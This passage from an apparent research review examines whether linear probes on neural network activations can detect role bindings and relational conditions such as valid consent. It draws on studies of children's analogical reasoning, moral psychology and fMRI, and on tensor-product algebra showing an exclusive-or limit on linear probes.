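| What sets Ziblets apart | Could a weighted sum identify them? | Did children learn from examples alone? |
|---|---|---|
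| All six features differ from those of other animals | Yes | Yes |
| Only the length of the tail differs | Yes | No |
| Eight features go together in a particular pattern | No | Yes |
| They have fewer buttons than tails and fingers combined | Yes | No |

A weighted sum cannot detect the pattern of eight features, because every feature is equally common among Ziblets and other animals. The average score is the same for both groups whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate them. Children still learned this category. A classifier can compare buttons with tails and fingers just by adding the tails and fingers and subtracting the buttons, but neither children nor adults learned this comparison from examples.

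The learners also saw only Ziblets during training, whereas researchers normally train a probe on labelled examples both with and without the concept. People's difficulty in learning a concept therefore cannot show that a probe would fail to read it from a network.

### Matching objects before relations

Young children often match things that look alike even when the task calls for matching things with the same role. *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning* (Richland, Morrison and Holyoak, 2006) tested this with pairs of pictures. In one picture a cat chases a mouse, and in the other a boy chases a girl. The experimenter points to the cat in the first picture and asks which thing in the second picture corresponds to it. The correct answer is the boy, because he is also chasing. Some versions of the second picture also contain a sitting cat. A child who chooses this cat has matched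 by appearance instead of role.

Some versions also had a second relation, such as a dog chasing the cat that chases the mouse. Morrison, Doumas and Richland report in *A computational account of children's analogical reasoning* that both the lookalike and the second relation made the task harder for children aged 3 to 4 and 6 to 7. Among those aged 13 to 14, only the second relation still had an effect.

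Psychologists disagree about why children improve. Gentner and Rattermann proposed a "relational shift", in which people stop relying on the appearance of objects as they learn more about a subject. They expect adults new to a field to go through the same shift. Graeme Halford emphasised working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In his account, children can handle a relation between two things from about age two, but can combine relations among three things only from about age five. Richland, Morrison and Holyoak suggested that young children also have trouble suppressing the obvious but wrong answer.

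A comparison across cultures supports this last explanation. In *Young children's analogical reasoning across cultures*, Richland, Chan and colleagues (2010) gave picture tasks of this kind to 60 children in Hong Kong and 58 in the United States, all aged three or four. The Hong Kong children did better on problems with two relations, which the researchers tentatively attribute to hearing more talk about actions and relationships at home. A lookalike reduced accuracy by similar amounts in every group. Overall, accuracy was 58 percent without a lookalike and 40 percent with one, compared with about 19 percent for guessing. If greater skill with relations protected children from lookalikes, the Hong Kong children's accuracy should have fallen less.

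Adults who understand a relation can also match objects instead. Morrison and colleagues cite an experiment by Waltz and colleagues in which adults chose more object matches and fewer relational ones when they had to keep other information in mind. Someone who gives a wrong answer may therefore still be able to represent the relation.

How researchers present a task also affects how well people reason about relations. In four experiments with 168 three- and four-year-olds, Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik (2019, *Transformations and transfer*) found that the children were surprisingly good at relational reasoning when the problem was about cause and effect. Kroupin and Carey (2022, *You cannot find what you are not looking for*) argue that some differences between age groups reflect what people expect to matter in a task rather than what they can represent.

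### Comparison and shared names

Children find it hard to treat a new noun as the name of a role. Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment in which Hall and Waxman showed three-and-a-half-year-olds a doll and told them it was a "blicket" because it was riding in a car. The children tended to apply the word to another doll that looked similar rather than to a different doll in a vehicle.

Comparing examples can help children notice relations. Christie and Gentner (2010), in *Where Hypotheses Come From*, showed three- and four-year-olds a picture of a black cat directly above an otherwise identical white cat and called it a "jiggy". They then asked the children to choose another jiggy from two pictures, one with an animal from the first picture in a different arrangement and one with new animals in the same arrangement. Children who had seen one example chose the matching arrangement 14 percent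 of the time. The researchers showed other children a second jiggy beside the first, such as a black dog above a white dog, and asked, "Can you see why these are both jiggies?" These children chose the matching arrangement 60 percent of the time.

A second example was not enough by itself. When children saw the two jiggies one after the other, with pictures of ordinary objects in between, they chose the matching arrangement only 13 percent of the time. The experimenter also left out the question, so this result does not separate the effect of the question from the effect of seeing the pictures together. Even with both kinds of help, children chose the matching arrangement 60 percent of the time, which was not reliably above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Children who compared had mostly lost their strong preference for the same animal, but only some of them consistently chose the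 relation.

A shared name can encourage children to look for what several things have in common. In another experiment that Gentner and Kurtz report, Gentner and Klibanoff told children that a knife is the "blick" for a watermelon and an axe is the "blick" for a tree. They then asked the children to pick the blick for a piece of paper from scissors (the correct answer), a pencil and another piece of paper. Four- and six-year-olds did better when they heard the new word than when the experimenter only said that the things went together in the same way. Three-year-olds guessed in both cases. Gentner, Anggoro and Klibanoff later found that three-year-olds could learn similar relational words if they also compared a series of examples, starting with very similar ones.

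The order of examples matters for other relations as well. Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds to match patterns such as small-big-small. The children could match this to another pattern of sizes but not to light-dark-light, which is also symmetrical. Children who first worked through all the easier matches could then see the similarity between the size and shading patterns. Gentner and Kurtz's explanation is that the children at first had separate relations for "bigger" and "darker", and that comparing patterns led them to a common relation, "greater", which applies to both size and shade.

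A network could have the same limitation as the younger children. Its representation of "Ana owns the room and consents to the entry" might have nothing in common with its representation of "Chloe owns the bicycle and consents to the ride". A probe that worked for rooms would then fail for bicycles, although both cases have the same structure.

### How a mind might store relations

On one account, people use explicit symbols, much like the predicates for Ana and Ben. The structure-mapping engine, a program by Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, works with descriptions such as CHASE(cat, mouse), where each animal's position in the brackets shows its role. Gentner and colleagues used the program to simulate how children's answers change with age. They represented older children's knowledge using a higher-order relation, which connects other relations, and left it out for younger children.

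Morrison and colleagues object that the program's working memory is unlimited, unlike people's. They also note that the simulation doesn't explain why a child who understands chasing would still choose a sitting cat.

Their alternative uses LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a computer model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak that binds roles to fillers by activating them at the same time. To represent a cat chasing a mouse, LISA alternates between activating the units for "cat" and "chaser" together and activating the units for "mouse" and "chased" together. To represent a mouse chasing a cat, it uses the same units but activates "mouse" with "chaser" and "cat" with "chased".

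Adding up each unit's activity over a full cycle would give the same totals for both situations, a bag of concepts that doesn't show which filler had which role. A reading at a single moment could show which role and filler were active together. A standard transformer does not use this kind of rhythm, so it must record roles in another way, such as the two matrices that Wattenberg and Viégas describe.

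Morrison and colleagues used LISA to simulate the picture task with chasing scenes. They varied how strongly active units suppress their competitors, with a level of 0.6 for ages three and four, 0.75 for six and seven, and 0.9 for 13 and 14. With weak suppression, the model often chose the lookalike or confused the relations. Varying suppression alone accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the children's results. The simulation shows that better suppression could explain the children's improvement, but not that it is the cause, because the researchers chose the levels and wrote the relations into the model by hand.

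LISA also provides a possible way to simplify a matching condition. When a dog chases a cat that chases a mouse, the cat both chases and is chased. If LISA stores two separate relations, it needs four bindings, because the cat appears twice. It can also store the scene as one relation with three roles, in which the cat fills a single role, "the one who is chased and chases". Richland and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong children did something similar. A network might also represent "the owner who consents" as one role. It could then detect valid consent without comparing the consenter with the owner.

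Leech, Mareschal and Cooper proposed in 2008 that people can draw analogies without explicit representations of relations. In their model, a relation is a change from one state to another, and seeing the change once makes a similar change come to mind. Morrison and colleagues reply that researchers have struggled to demonstrate this effect in adults, and that people can also reason about relations deliberately and flexibly.

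Another model, BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), learns relations as weights. Hongjing Lu, Dawn Chen and Keith Holyoak published it in 2012. It receives a list of features for each of two things, such as two animals, and learns from examples which pairs stand in a given relation. In simplified form, its score for a pair is:

s(A, B) = u·a + v·b

Here a and b are the features of A and B, and u and v are the weights for each position. For "larger than", u can give size a weight of 1 and v can give it a weight of −1. If an elephant has size 9 and a dog has size 4, the score is 5 for "the elephant is larger than the dog" and −5 for "the dog is larger than the elephant". The full model learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and it builds on what it has already learned about attributes such as "large".

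BART matters for claim 2 because it shows that a weighted sum can make some relational judgements correctly, including for role-swapped pairs. But BART receives the features of A and B in separate positions, so the binding is already in its input. A linear probe on a language model receives a single activation, so it can do the same calculation only if the network consistently keeps A and B separate in that activation.

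A weighted sum also has difficulty with questions of sameness. Suppose that Ana and Ben are due equal pay, and that the score is Ana's pay minus Ben's. The score is −30 for the division (60, 90), 0 for (60, 60) and 30 for (90, 60). A single threshold cannot separate fair from unfair because the fair division scores between the two unfair ones. It could if an earlier step had computed the absolute difference in pay. The matching condition on valid consent raises a similar problem.

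## Studies of roles and relations in human moral judgment

People can learn relational categories such as barrier and thief, though often with difficulty. Psychologists have studied whether people use the same ability when they decide what someone ought to do. They have rewritten moral stories, compared relationships, asked what one wrong act reveals about a person, and recorded brain activity while people read about who did what to whom.

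### Moral choices and familiar stories

If people reason about morality by analogy, a story they know well should influence their judgment of a new case with the same structure, even if the setting is different. *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 364 Iranian students and 48 American undergraduates. The team included Gentner, who developed structure-mapping theory.

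One experiment used the Iranian story of Pourya Vali, the most famous wrestler of his time. Before a match, he overhears his young opponent's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali loses on purpose. The researchers never showed participants this story. Each participant read one of four new versions about a man called Ali and decided whether he should win or lose:

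- In the new setting, Ali plays ping-pong, and his opponent needs the prize money to get married.
- In the changed structure, Ali is a wrestler, but the mother wants her son to win so that he can buy her expensive clothes.
- In the version with both changes, Ali plays ping-pong and the mother wants clothes.
- In the changed value, Ali is the challenger, and the mother prays that her son, the champion, will keep his status.

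The other experiment used a story from the Iran–Iraq war about Hossein, a boy who stops a column of tanks by jumping under one with a grenade. One version moved the story to the war in Bosnia and replaced the tanks with buses. In the version with a changed structure, the boy could also run to his commander, who would order a strike on the tanks. In the version with a changed value, the boy was a Serb fighting Bosnians, so he was no longer defending Muslim land. American participants read translations of the stories, and the sporting stories used names, sports and places more familiar to them.

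The table shows how many participants chose the sacrifice, which meant losing the match or dying to stop the convoy.

| Version | Iranians, match | Americans, match | Iranians, war | Americans, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | 83% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Changed structure | 65% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Both changes | 82% | 0% | 45% | 25% |
| Changed value | 68% | 0% | 30% | 22% |

Comparing versions with the same setting provides little evidence that structure affected Iranians' choices. In the two ping-pong versions, 83 percent chose sacrifice when the prize would pay for a wedding and 82 percent when it would pay for clothes. The two Bosnian versions also gave similar results, at 50 and 45 percent. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise that Iranians chose sacrifice more often with a new setting than with a changed structure, but the two versions behind that comparison differ in both setting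 and structure.

The researchers expected fewer sacrifices in the version with both changes. They suggest that this version reminded people of other stories that praise sacrifice, including one about another wrestler. In the sporting experiment, 31 percent of Iranians who read this version named a story other than Pourya Vali's, compared with 12 percent of those who read the version with only a new setting. This could explain the result, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because changing the structure may block one analogy and prompt another.

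The reasons participants gave fit the theory better. Among Iranians who thought Ali should lose, 66 mentioned a structural similarity to the original story and 32 a surface similarity. Among those who thought he should win, 20 mentioned a structural difference and only two a surface difference. However, participants gave these reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying a decision they had made in some other way.

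Changing the structure also changed how much good the sacrifice would do. A wedding is a better reason to lose a match than expensive clothes, and dying under a tank is less necessary if a commander can order a strike. Someone who had never heard the original stories might notice this too. The American group was meant to rule out this explanation, but so few Americans chose to lose the match that a weaker reason could hardly lower the number. In the war experiment, Americans and Iranians chose sacrifice most often in the same two versions. With only about a dozen Americans per version, the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

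The changed-value version of the match comes closest to a role-swapped pair, because the champion and the challenger exchange places. Sacrifice fell to about the same level as when the structure changed, as structure-mapping theory would predict. In the war version, by contrast, the boy is still a defender but now belongs to another group, a change that a strict structure match would ignore. Iranians may simply have sympathised more with the Bosnian side.

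A companion paper, *Analogy and moral decision making* (Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues, 2009), also concludes that access to structurally similar stories explains the differences between versions and between cultures. In his dissertation, Dehghani (2009) used MoralDM, a computer model that combines general rules with analogies, to simulate results from the Iranian and American experiments. The simulation shows that analogy could produce such choices, but people might reach them another way.

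### The same act in different relationships

*Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (Rai and Fiske, 2011) proposes that people's moral judgments serve to maintain their social relationships. The theory has four moral motives, each linked to a basic type of relationship. It predicts that people may see any act as right or wrong, depending on which motive they apply and how they understand the relationship.

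Suppose that Ben enters Ana's room without asking. The table applies the four motives to this act.

| Motive | What it asks of people | Ben's entry may seem right if | It may seem wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | To care for the group and protect it from threats | Ana is his sister and is ill | Ana's family sees him as a threat |
| Hierarchy | To respect rank, and to protect those of lower rank | He is an officer inspecting a recruit's room | He is the recruit and she is the officer |
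| Equality | To treat each other alike and return favours in kind | Ana enters his room in the same way | He keeps his own room locked |
| Proportionality | To match rewards to contributions | He paid for most of the room's upkeep | He contributed nothing |

The four motives require different information. Hierarchy depends on who has the higher rank, so swapping the officer and the recruit changes the judgment. Under Unity, it may be enough to know that Ana and Ben belong to the same family, which is true whichever of them is named first. Equality requires comparing what each of them does, and Proportionality requires knowing who contributed what.

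Rai and Fiske also describe obligations that arise from combinations of relationships. For example, if you are my friend, you betray me by helping my enemy. This obligation has a matching condition, which is that the person you help must be the same person who is my enemy.

Rai and Fiske contrast their theory with the work of Elliot Turiel and others, who separate moral rules from social conventions. On that view, a school can change its rule about uniforms, but hitting a classmate is wrong whatever those in authority say. These psychologists attribute favouring one's own group or obeying a cruel order to social influences that distort moral judgment. Rai and Fiske object that this treats sincere moral disagreements as mistakes. They discuss a Syrian woman who was kidnapped and raped. Her brother then killed her, and her family celebrated. Rai and Fiske do not condone the killing, but they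 think the family saw it as a moral obligation.

The two sides disagree about whether relationships determine what is wrong or only bias people's judgment of it. Resolving this would not settle whether people represent moral situations by their relational structure, since even a universal rule against hitting a classmate involves two roles, the child who hits and the child who is hit.

Much of the research that Rai and Fiske cite shows that context matters, which is a weaker claim than structure-mapping theory makes. For example, people prefer different ways of sharing in families and at work. They might compare the relations in each situation, but they might also label one situation "family" and the other "work" and apply a rule for each label. The label is an attribute of the situation, so they could apply the rule without keeping track of anyone's role. A better test would keep the people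 and the setting the same and swap only their roles, as with the officer and the recruit. It could then check whether participants make the same distinction in a new setting, such as a hospital.

Christie (2017), in *Structure Mapping For Social Learning*, proposes that analogy helps children learn social structures such as kinship and hierarchy, just as it helps them learn verbs and spatial relations. If so, a child might use the relationship between parent and child to understand the one between teacher and pupil. This proposal connects the two theories, but Christie argues for studying it and does not test it on moral judgments.

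### Looking for an agent and a patient

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein propose a simpler relational structure. On their dyadic account, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever the act affects. The more closely the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. An adult who deliberately kicks a baby fits it well, but a baby who kicks an adult does not, because babies have little control over what they do and adults are harder to hurt.

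Gray and Schein define harm as harm that the observer perceives, and they use this definition to explain why people condemn acts that seem to have no victim. Someone who objects to a private sexual act, for example, may believe that it damages the people involved or society. Critics can reply that people sometimes condemn the act first and look for a victim afterwards. The perceived victim need not have a claim against the agent, so the dyadic account does not imply that all duties are directed.

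The template requires binding, since it specifies who harms whom. It also has a matching condition, because the vulnerable person must be the one who suffers the harm.

People can identify these roles very quickly. *Thematic roles* describes an experiment in which Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed adults scenes such as a girl pushing a boy. After seeing a scene for only 37 milliseconds, participants could answer questions such as "is the boy performing the action?" more accurately than by guessing. They could have done this by recognising a pusher and a person being pushed, without a general idea of agent and patient, but many researchers think the speed suggests that people have this general idea. The experiment supports one part of the dyadic account, but participants were not asked to judge whether the push was wrong.

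### Judging acts and people by their attributes

Some moral judgments, such as those based on disgust, seem to depend less on roles. In 2012, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues linked disgust to acts that people condemn for involving an abnormal use of the body. Someone who feels this disgust may respond to the act itself, regardless of who does it to whom. Yet disgust may also depend on how the people involved are related, since the same person may be disgusted by sex between siblings but not by sex between strangers.

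People also judge character. Rai and Fiske call virtues and vices, such as honesty and laziness, "quasi-moral" traits and describe them as a "penumbra" around the moral motives. They argue that people care about these traits because they help show who would make a good friend, partner or leader. If so, an observer can store "Ben is dishonest" as an attribute even though the reason for storing it concerns Ben's relationships.

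Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns by theme. The established foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a later version adds liberty. In the theory, care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they hold groups together. This meaning of "binding" is unrelated to recording who fills which role.

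Some researchers train probes on language models using the moral foundations as labels. These labels help identify what a passage is about, but they often leave out roles. "Ana hurt Ben" and "Ben hurt Ana" both describe violations of care, so a classifier could label both correctly without representing who hurt whom.

In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) tested whether people group moral violations in a similar way by asking 372 participants to predict behaviour. A participant might read that someone had pushed ahead in a long line, then estimate how likely that person was to drive past an injured man without helping. The researchers chose violations that earlier participants had rated as about equally wrong. They also included harmless acts, such as parasailing, and breaches of etiquette, such as bumping into someone without apologising.

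If people grouped violations as moral foundations theory does, a fairness violation should suggest a care violation more strongly than it suggests an authority violation. Averaged over predictions in both directions, the estimates were 52 percent for fairness and care and 57 percent for fairness and authority. Care, fairness, loyalty and authority violations formed one group with bad manners, while purity and liberty violations were separate from it. Landy and Bartels note that moral foundations theory need not predict how ordinary people organise their concepts, so these results do not refute its account of where moral concerns come from.

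The isolation of purity does not necessarily show that people separate attributes from relations, because liberty was also separate, and its examples included a parent forcing a daughter to enrol in a pre-medical course, which clearly has two roles. Pairs of purity violations averaged only 36 percent, about the same as a purity violation paired with a care violation. People may have grouped the violations by how common they thought each one was, or by what sort of person would commit it. A later experiment by Landy and Bartels accounted for the frequency of the violations, and its results still fitted their grouping better than the one based on moral foundations.

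This study also encouraged participants to think about character by asking them to infer what a person would do from something that person had already done. People can make such predictions while knowing exactly who wronged whom. The study therefore shows that people find moral violations informative about a person, but it cannot show whether they would recognise the same violation if the wrongdoer and victim swapped roles.

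### Reading roles from brain activity

In 2015, the neuroscientist Steven Frankland and the psychologist Joshua Greene published a study that did swap who acted and who was acted on. People read sentences such as "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather" during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The sentences could be active or passive, so readers could not identify the kicker just by who was mentioned first.

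*A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes a linear classifier that used activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex to distinguish the meanings of role-swapped sentences. It was correct about 57 percent of the time, while guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. People almost never confuse such sentences, so the classifier recovered only a little of what the readers understood. This may be partly because fMRI is a coarse measure. According to Yale Scientific's *Who's on First?*, each small region in the analysis contained roughly a million neurons.

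The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded to the moral content of the sentences, and it responded more when the grandfather kicked the baby than when the baby kicked the grandfather. Activity in the temporal region predicted this difference. Another region also distinguished the sentences but did not predict the amygdala's response. This suggests that the brain's emotional response uses the role information in the temporal region, although a correlation cannot prove it.

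This is evidence against claim 2 for human brains, because a linear classifier detected who kicked whom, a difference that a bag of concepts would lose. But the experiment measured an emotional response and did not establish that a linear classifier could detect a judgment that the kick was wrong.

Frankland and Greene then tested whether a classifier could recognise roles in new events. They showed 25 people sentences that combined a man, a girl, a dog and a cat with five verbs, such as "chased" and "scratched". They trained classifiers on four of the verbs and tested them on the fifth, so a classifier for agents had to recognise the cat as the one acting even when the verb was new. Two neighbouring brain areas seemed to specialise, one in the agent and the other in the patient. Frankland and Greene compared them to a computer's data registers, which hold the current values of different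 variables.

Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, questioned this separation. They proposed that the brain represents "the cat chased the dog" by adding a pattern for cat-as-agent to a pattern for dog-as-patient. Leaving out the verb, the two directions of the chase are:

- cat_agent + dog_patient
- dog_agent + cat_patient

The sums differ because the same animal has a different pattern in each role. Both patterns can occupy the same part of the brain. This resembles the Ax + By scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe for neural networks.

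To test the idea, Lalisse and Smolensky reanalysed data from the second experiment. They compared models that predicted brain activity from the agent alone or the patient alone with a combined model that used both. If an area represented only agents, adding information about patients should not have improved predictions of its activity. But the combined model did better in both areas. Accuracy in identifying patients rose from 25.6 to 26.3 percent in the supposed agent area and from 26.5 to 27.3 percent in the patient area, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

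These improvements are tiny, and Lalisse and Smolensky call their analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also tested whether the patterns were specific to roles by swapping the agent and patient labels. Accuracy was mostly close to chance, as it should be for role-specific patterns, but one result was still reliably above chance. The data are therefore better evidence that both areas contain information about both participants than that the brain uses this particular code.

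*Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene, 2020) examined the roles in more detail, using data from 48 people who read 240 sentences about animals. It compared models based on which animals a sentence mentioned, on broad roles such as "the cow acts", and on narrow roles such as "the cow chases". The temporal region reused broad roles across different verbs. A region at the front of the brain reused narrow roles and could also distinguish role-swapped sentences.

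They found that activity in the temporal region reflects causal roles more closely than grammatical ones. In "the hawk frightened the moose", the hawk causes a change in the moose's mind. In "the hawk noticed the moose", the hawk is still the subject, but the moose causes a change in the hawk's mind. Activity in the region fitted a model that grouped the frightening hawk with the noticed moose, as causes. This could help with moral judgment, since blame often depends on who caused what. But a moose does nothing wrong by being noticed, so the causal role alone cannot identify who is to blame.

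The models in this later study predicted brain activity by adding up weighted features of each sentence. Those features already included combinations such as "cow as chaser", so the researchers had supplied the binding. The linear classifiers in the 2015 study had to recover roles from the brain activity itself, so that study tests claim 2 more directly.

Brain injuries provide some evidence that people need regions like these to understand roles. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* reviews studies of people who have trouble with reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly fill either role. These studies link the difficulty to damage in left temporal and parietal areas, though some researchers attribute it to short-term memory. Such damage is roughly comparable to ablation in a language model, but it affects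 far more than one direction or one kind of information.

The sentences in the scanning experiments also involved only one relation between two participants. Valid consent adds a matching condition, and a linear classifier that can identify who kicked whom may still be unable to tell whether that condition is met.

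## Mathematical results on what a linear probe can read

Brain scans are too coarse to show what a linear classifier could detect with complete information, but researchers can read every number in a language model's activations. Whether a linear probe can detect valid consent depends on how the network combines roles and fillers into those numbers. For simple ways of combining them, the answer follows from a few lines of algebra.

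### Adding concept vectors

The simplest scheme represents a passage as the sum of the vectors for its concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* formalises the linear representation hypothesis in this way. Under this scheme, "Ana consents to Ben entering" and "Ben consents to Ana entering" both become ana + consent + ben + enter, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. A network trained to reverse a list of digits needs more than plain addition, because it has to distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, and the sum of the three digit vectors is the same for both.

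The original cases about Ana's room are a weaker test of binding. Written as predicates, one case names Ana twice and Ben once, and the other does the reverse. If every mention added a vector, the sums would be 2ana + ben and ana + 2ben, plus the same remaining concepts. A probe could tell these apart from the name counts alone, without any information about who consented. A fair test therefore needs descriptions that mention each person equally often.

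One remedy is to treat "Ana as consenter" and "Ana as owner" as separate concepts with unrelated vectors. But 10,000 people and 20 roles would then require 200,000 vectors, and nothing would connect Ana the consenter with Ana the owner.

### Multiplying roles by fillers

Tensor product representations also add vectors together, but build each vector from a role and a filler. Smolensky developed them in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), partly in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks could not adequately represent structure.

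The tensor product f⊗r is the list of all products of a number in f with a number in r. For example, (1, 2)⊗(3, 4) contains 3, 4, 6 and 8. Let f_A and f_B stand for Ana and Ben, r₁ for the consenter and r₂ for the person entering. Leaving out everything the two descriptions share, they become:

- T₁ = f_A⊗r₁ + f_B⊗r₂ (Ana consents to Ben entering)
- T₂ = f_B⊗r₁ + f_A⊗r₂ (Ben consents to Ana entering)

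Suppose that the filler vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to each other, and that the same is true of the role vectors. Now give a linear probe these weights:

W = (f_A − f_B)⊗(r₁ − r₂)

The inner product of two tensor products is the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles. In T₁, the term f_A⊗r₁ therefore contributes 1 × 1 and the term f_B⊗r₂ contributes (−1) × (−1), so the score is 2. In T₂, both terms contribute −1, so the score is −2. With a threshold of zero, this linear probe always correctly identifies which of the two consented.

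The probe's weights test only for Ana and Ben. If Chloe's and Dev's vectors are at right angles to Ana's and Ben's, the score is 0 whichever of Chloe and Dev consents, even though the activation still contains the binding.

A linear probe can solve this problem for everyone on a fixed list if it has a separate set of weights for each person. Smolensky proved that a filler can be recovered exactly if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There is then a vector u₁ whose inner product with r₁ is 1 and whose inner product with every other role vector is 0. Multiplying the stored table of numbers by u₁ returns the consenter's vector and cancels everything else. This operation, called unbinding, is linear, and so is comparing the result with each person on the list. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*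 combines these two steps with a third, which approximately reverses the network's own transformation, into a single matrix of probe weights.

This qualifies the claim in *A Bag of Concepts?* that reading a role back requires multiplying activation values together. Fixed weights are enough if the researcher chooses the role and the list of people in advance. Multiplication is needed when the person to look for must also be read from the activation, as in "Is the consenter whoever owns the room?"

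Some probes can also generalise to people who were not on the list, by combining a role with an attribute of the person who fills it. If the vectors for all children share a component g, the weights g⊗u₁ detect that the consenter is a child, whichever child it is.

Unbinding is less reliable when two roles have similar vectors. Owners often consent to the use of their own things, so a network might store "owner" and "consenter" in similar directions. Suppose that Ana owns the room, Ben consents, and the two role vectors have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6. Multiplying by the consenter vector returns f_B + 0.6f_A, so the result partly identifies Ana as the consenter. The exact unbinding vector, which differs from the consenter vector, removes this error.

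Random role vectors cause smaller errors of the same kind. In Smolensky's analysis, the expected size of each error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of entries in each role vector. With 1,000 entries, a structure could contain about 40 bindings before the expected errors added up to the size of the correct answer. This estimate is cautious because it ignores that positive and negative errors partly cancel.

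Nesting one relation inside another does not by itself prevent a linear probe from reading them. Smolensky's method also applies to structures within structures, and he showed that a linear operation can extract either half of a nested pair. A probe could therefore read who enters from a representation of CONSENT(Ana, ENTER(Ben, room)), even though CONSENT is a higher-order relation in Gentner's sense.

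### Requiring the same person in two roles

Valid consent is harder because it depends on whether the person who consents is the one with the authority to do so. Suppose either Ana or Ben owns the room, and one of them consents to a third person entering. Let x be +1 if Ana is the owner and −1 if Ben is, and let y be +1 if Ana consents and −1 if Ben does. Leaving aside other sources of authority, consent is valid when x and y are equal, that is, when their product is +1.

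A linear probe gives the score w₁x + w₂y + b, and a score above zero counts as valid. The two valid cases therefore require:

- w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 (Ana owns and consents)
- −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 (Ben owns and consents)

Adding these gives 2b > 0. The two invalid cases require:

- w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 (Ana owns, Ben consents)
- −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (Ben owns, Ana consents)

Adding these gives 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. A quadratic probe can multiply activation values together, so it can classify all four by computing xy.

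This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a pattern that a weighted sum cannot detect. The two sides of each comparison cancel, so valid and invalid consent have the same average activation. If a probe's weights were the difference between these averages, they would all be zero.

More dimensions do not help if the network uses a tensor product with separate roles for the owner and the consenter. Write T(A, B) for the case in which Ana owns and Ben consents. Then, whatever the vectors for people and roles are:

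T(A, A) + T(B, B) = T(A, B) + T(B, A)

The two valid cases together contain Ana and Ben once each as owner and once each as consenter, and so do the two invalid cases. If a representation adds one contribution from the owner and another from the consenter, a linear probe's scores for the valid cases must therefore have the same total as its scores for the invalid cases. The probe cannot score both valid cases above zero without also scoring at least one invalid case above zero. This limit applies to the scheme of Wattenberg and Viégas, which adds Ax and By. Smolensky found the same pattern in the strings ax, bx, ay and by, and used it to show that a simple linear memory cannot store some associations exactly.

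A probe can still get three of the four cases right, which leads to a ceiling for any number of people. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of matches and mismatches, and every combination of people within each group is equally common. Since every two people form a set of four such cases, a linear probe on this kind of activation can be at most 75 percent accurate. It can reach that ceiling by ranking people in an arbitrary order, such as alphabetically, and accepting consent whenever the consenter ranks at least as high as the owner. It then accepts all the matches and half of the mismatches. An accuracy of 75 percent would therefore be no evidence that the probe had detected a match.

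Accuracy can be much higher on a less balanced test. If Ana owns the room in 95 percent of cases, a probe that detects only whether Ana consents is right 95 percent of the time.

Equal pay raises the same problem. If the activation contains only the two amounts, a linear probe scores the fair division (75, 75) halfway between the unfair divisions (60, 90) and (90, 60), whatever its weights are.

For consent, a quadratic probe can unbind the vectors for the owner and the consenter and take their inner product. If the vectors are orthonormal, the result is 1 when the owner and the consenter are the same person and 0 otherwise. Unlike a list of weights for known people, this method also works for Chloe and Dev. But a probe that uses every product of two activation values has many more weights than a linear probe, since an activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million such products.

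### Letting the network do the comparison

A linear probe can detect the match if an earlier layer has already made the comparison. Suppose that the layer computes the absolute value of x + y:

| Owner | Consenter | x + y | Absolute value | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Ana | Ben | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ben | Ana | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ben | Ben | −2 | 2 | Yes |

The layer can compute |x + y| by adding the outputs of two ordinary units, one that outputs x + y when that is positive and one that outputs −x − y when that is positive. If the network writes the total into the residual stream, a probe needs only one direction and a threshold of 1.

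A layer needs a nonlinear step to make anything readable by a linear probe that wasn't already. If a layer only multiplies the activation h by a matrix M, a probe with weights w on the result computes w·(Mh), and a linear probe with weights Mᵀw could already compute the same value from h. Transformers have suitable nonlinear steps in both their feed-forward layers, which contain units like the two above, and attention, which moves information between positions and takes inner products of vectors computed at those positions.

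A linear probe can also read the match if the network stores the bindings differently. Smolensky describes storing a relation between two things as a product of vectors for the relation and both things. If a network similarly stored the owner and consenter together as f_owner⊗f_consenter, a table of the products of their entries, a probe could sum the table's diagonal. With orthonormal vectors for people, the sum is 1 if the owner and consenter are the same person and 0 otherwise. The same probe works for new people, although vectors of 100 numbers per person would need a table of 10,000.

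Networks do learn comparisons of this kind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes networks trained to track parity, or whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. For a sequence of two digits, parity is the same problem as matching the owner with the consenter. Linear probes on these networks were at least 99.97 percent accurate. The distinction between "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network also depends on whether a disc's colour matches that of the player to move.

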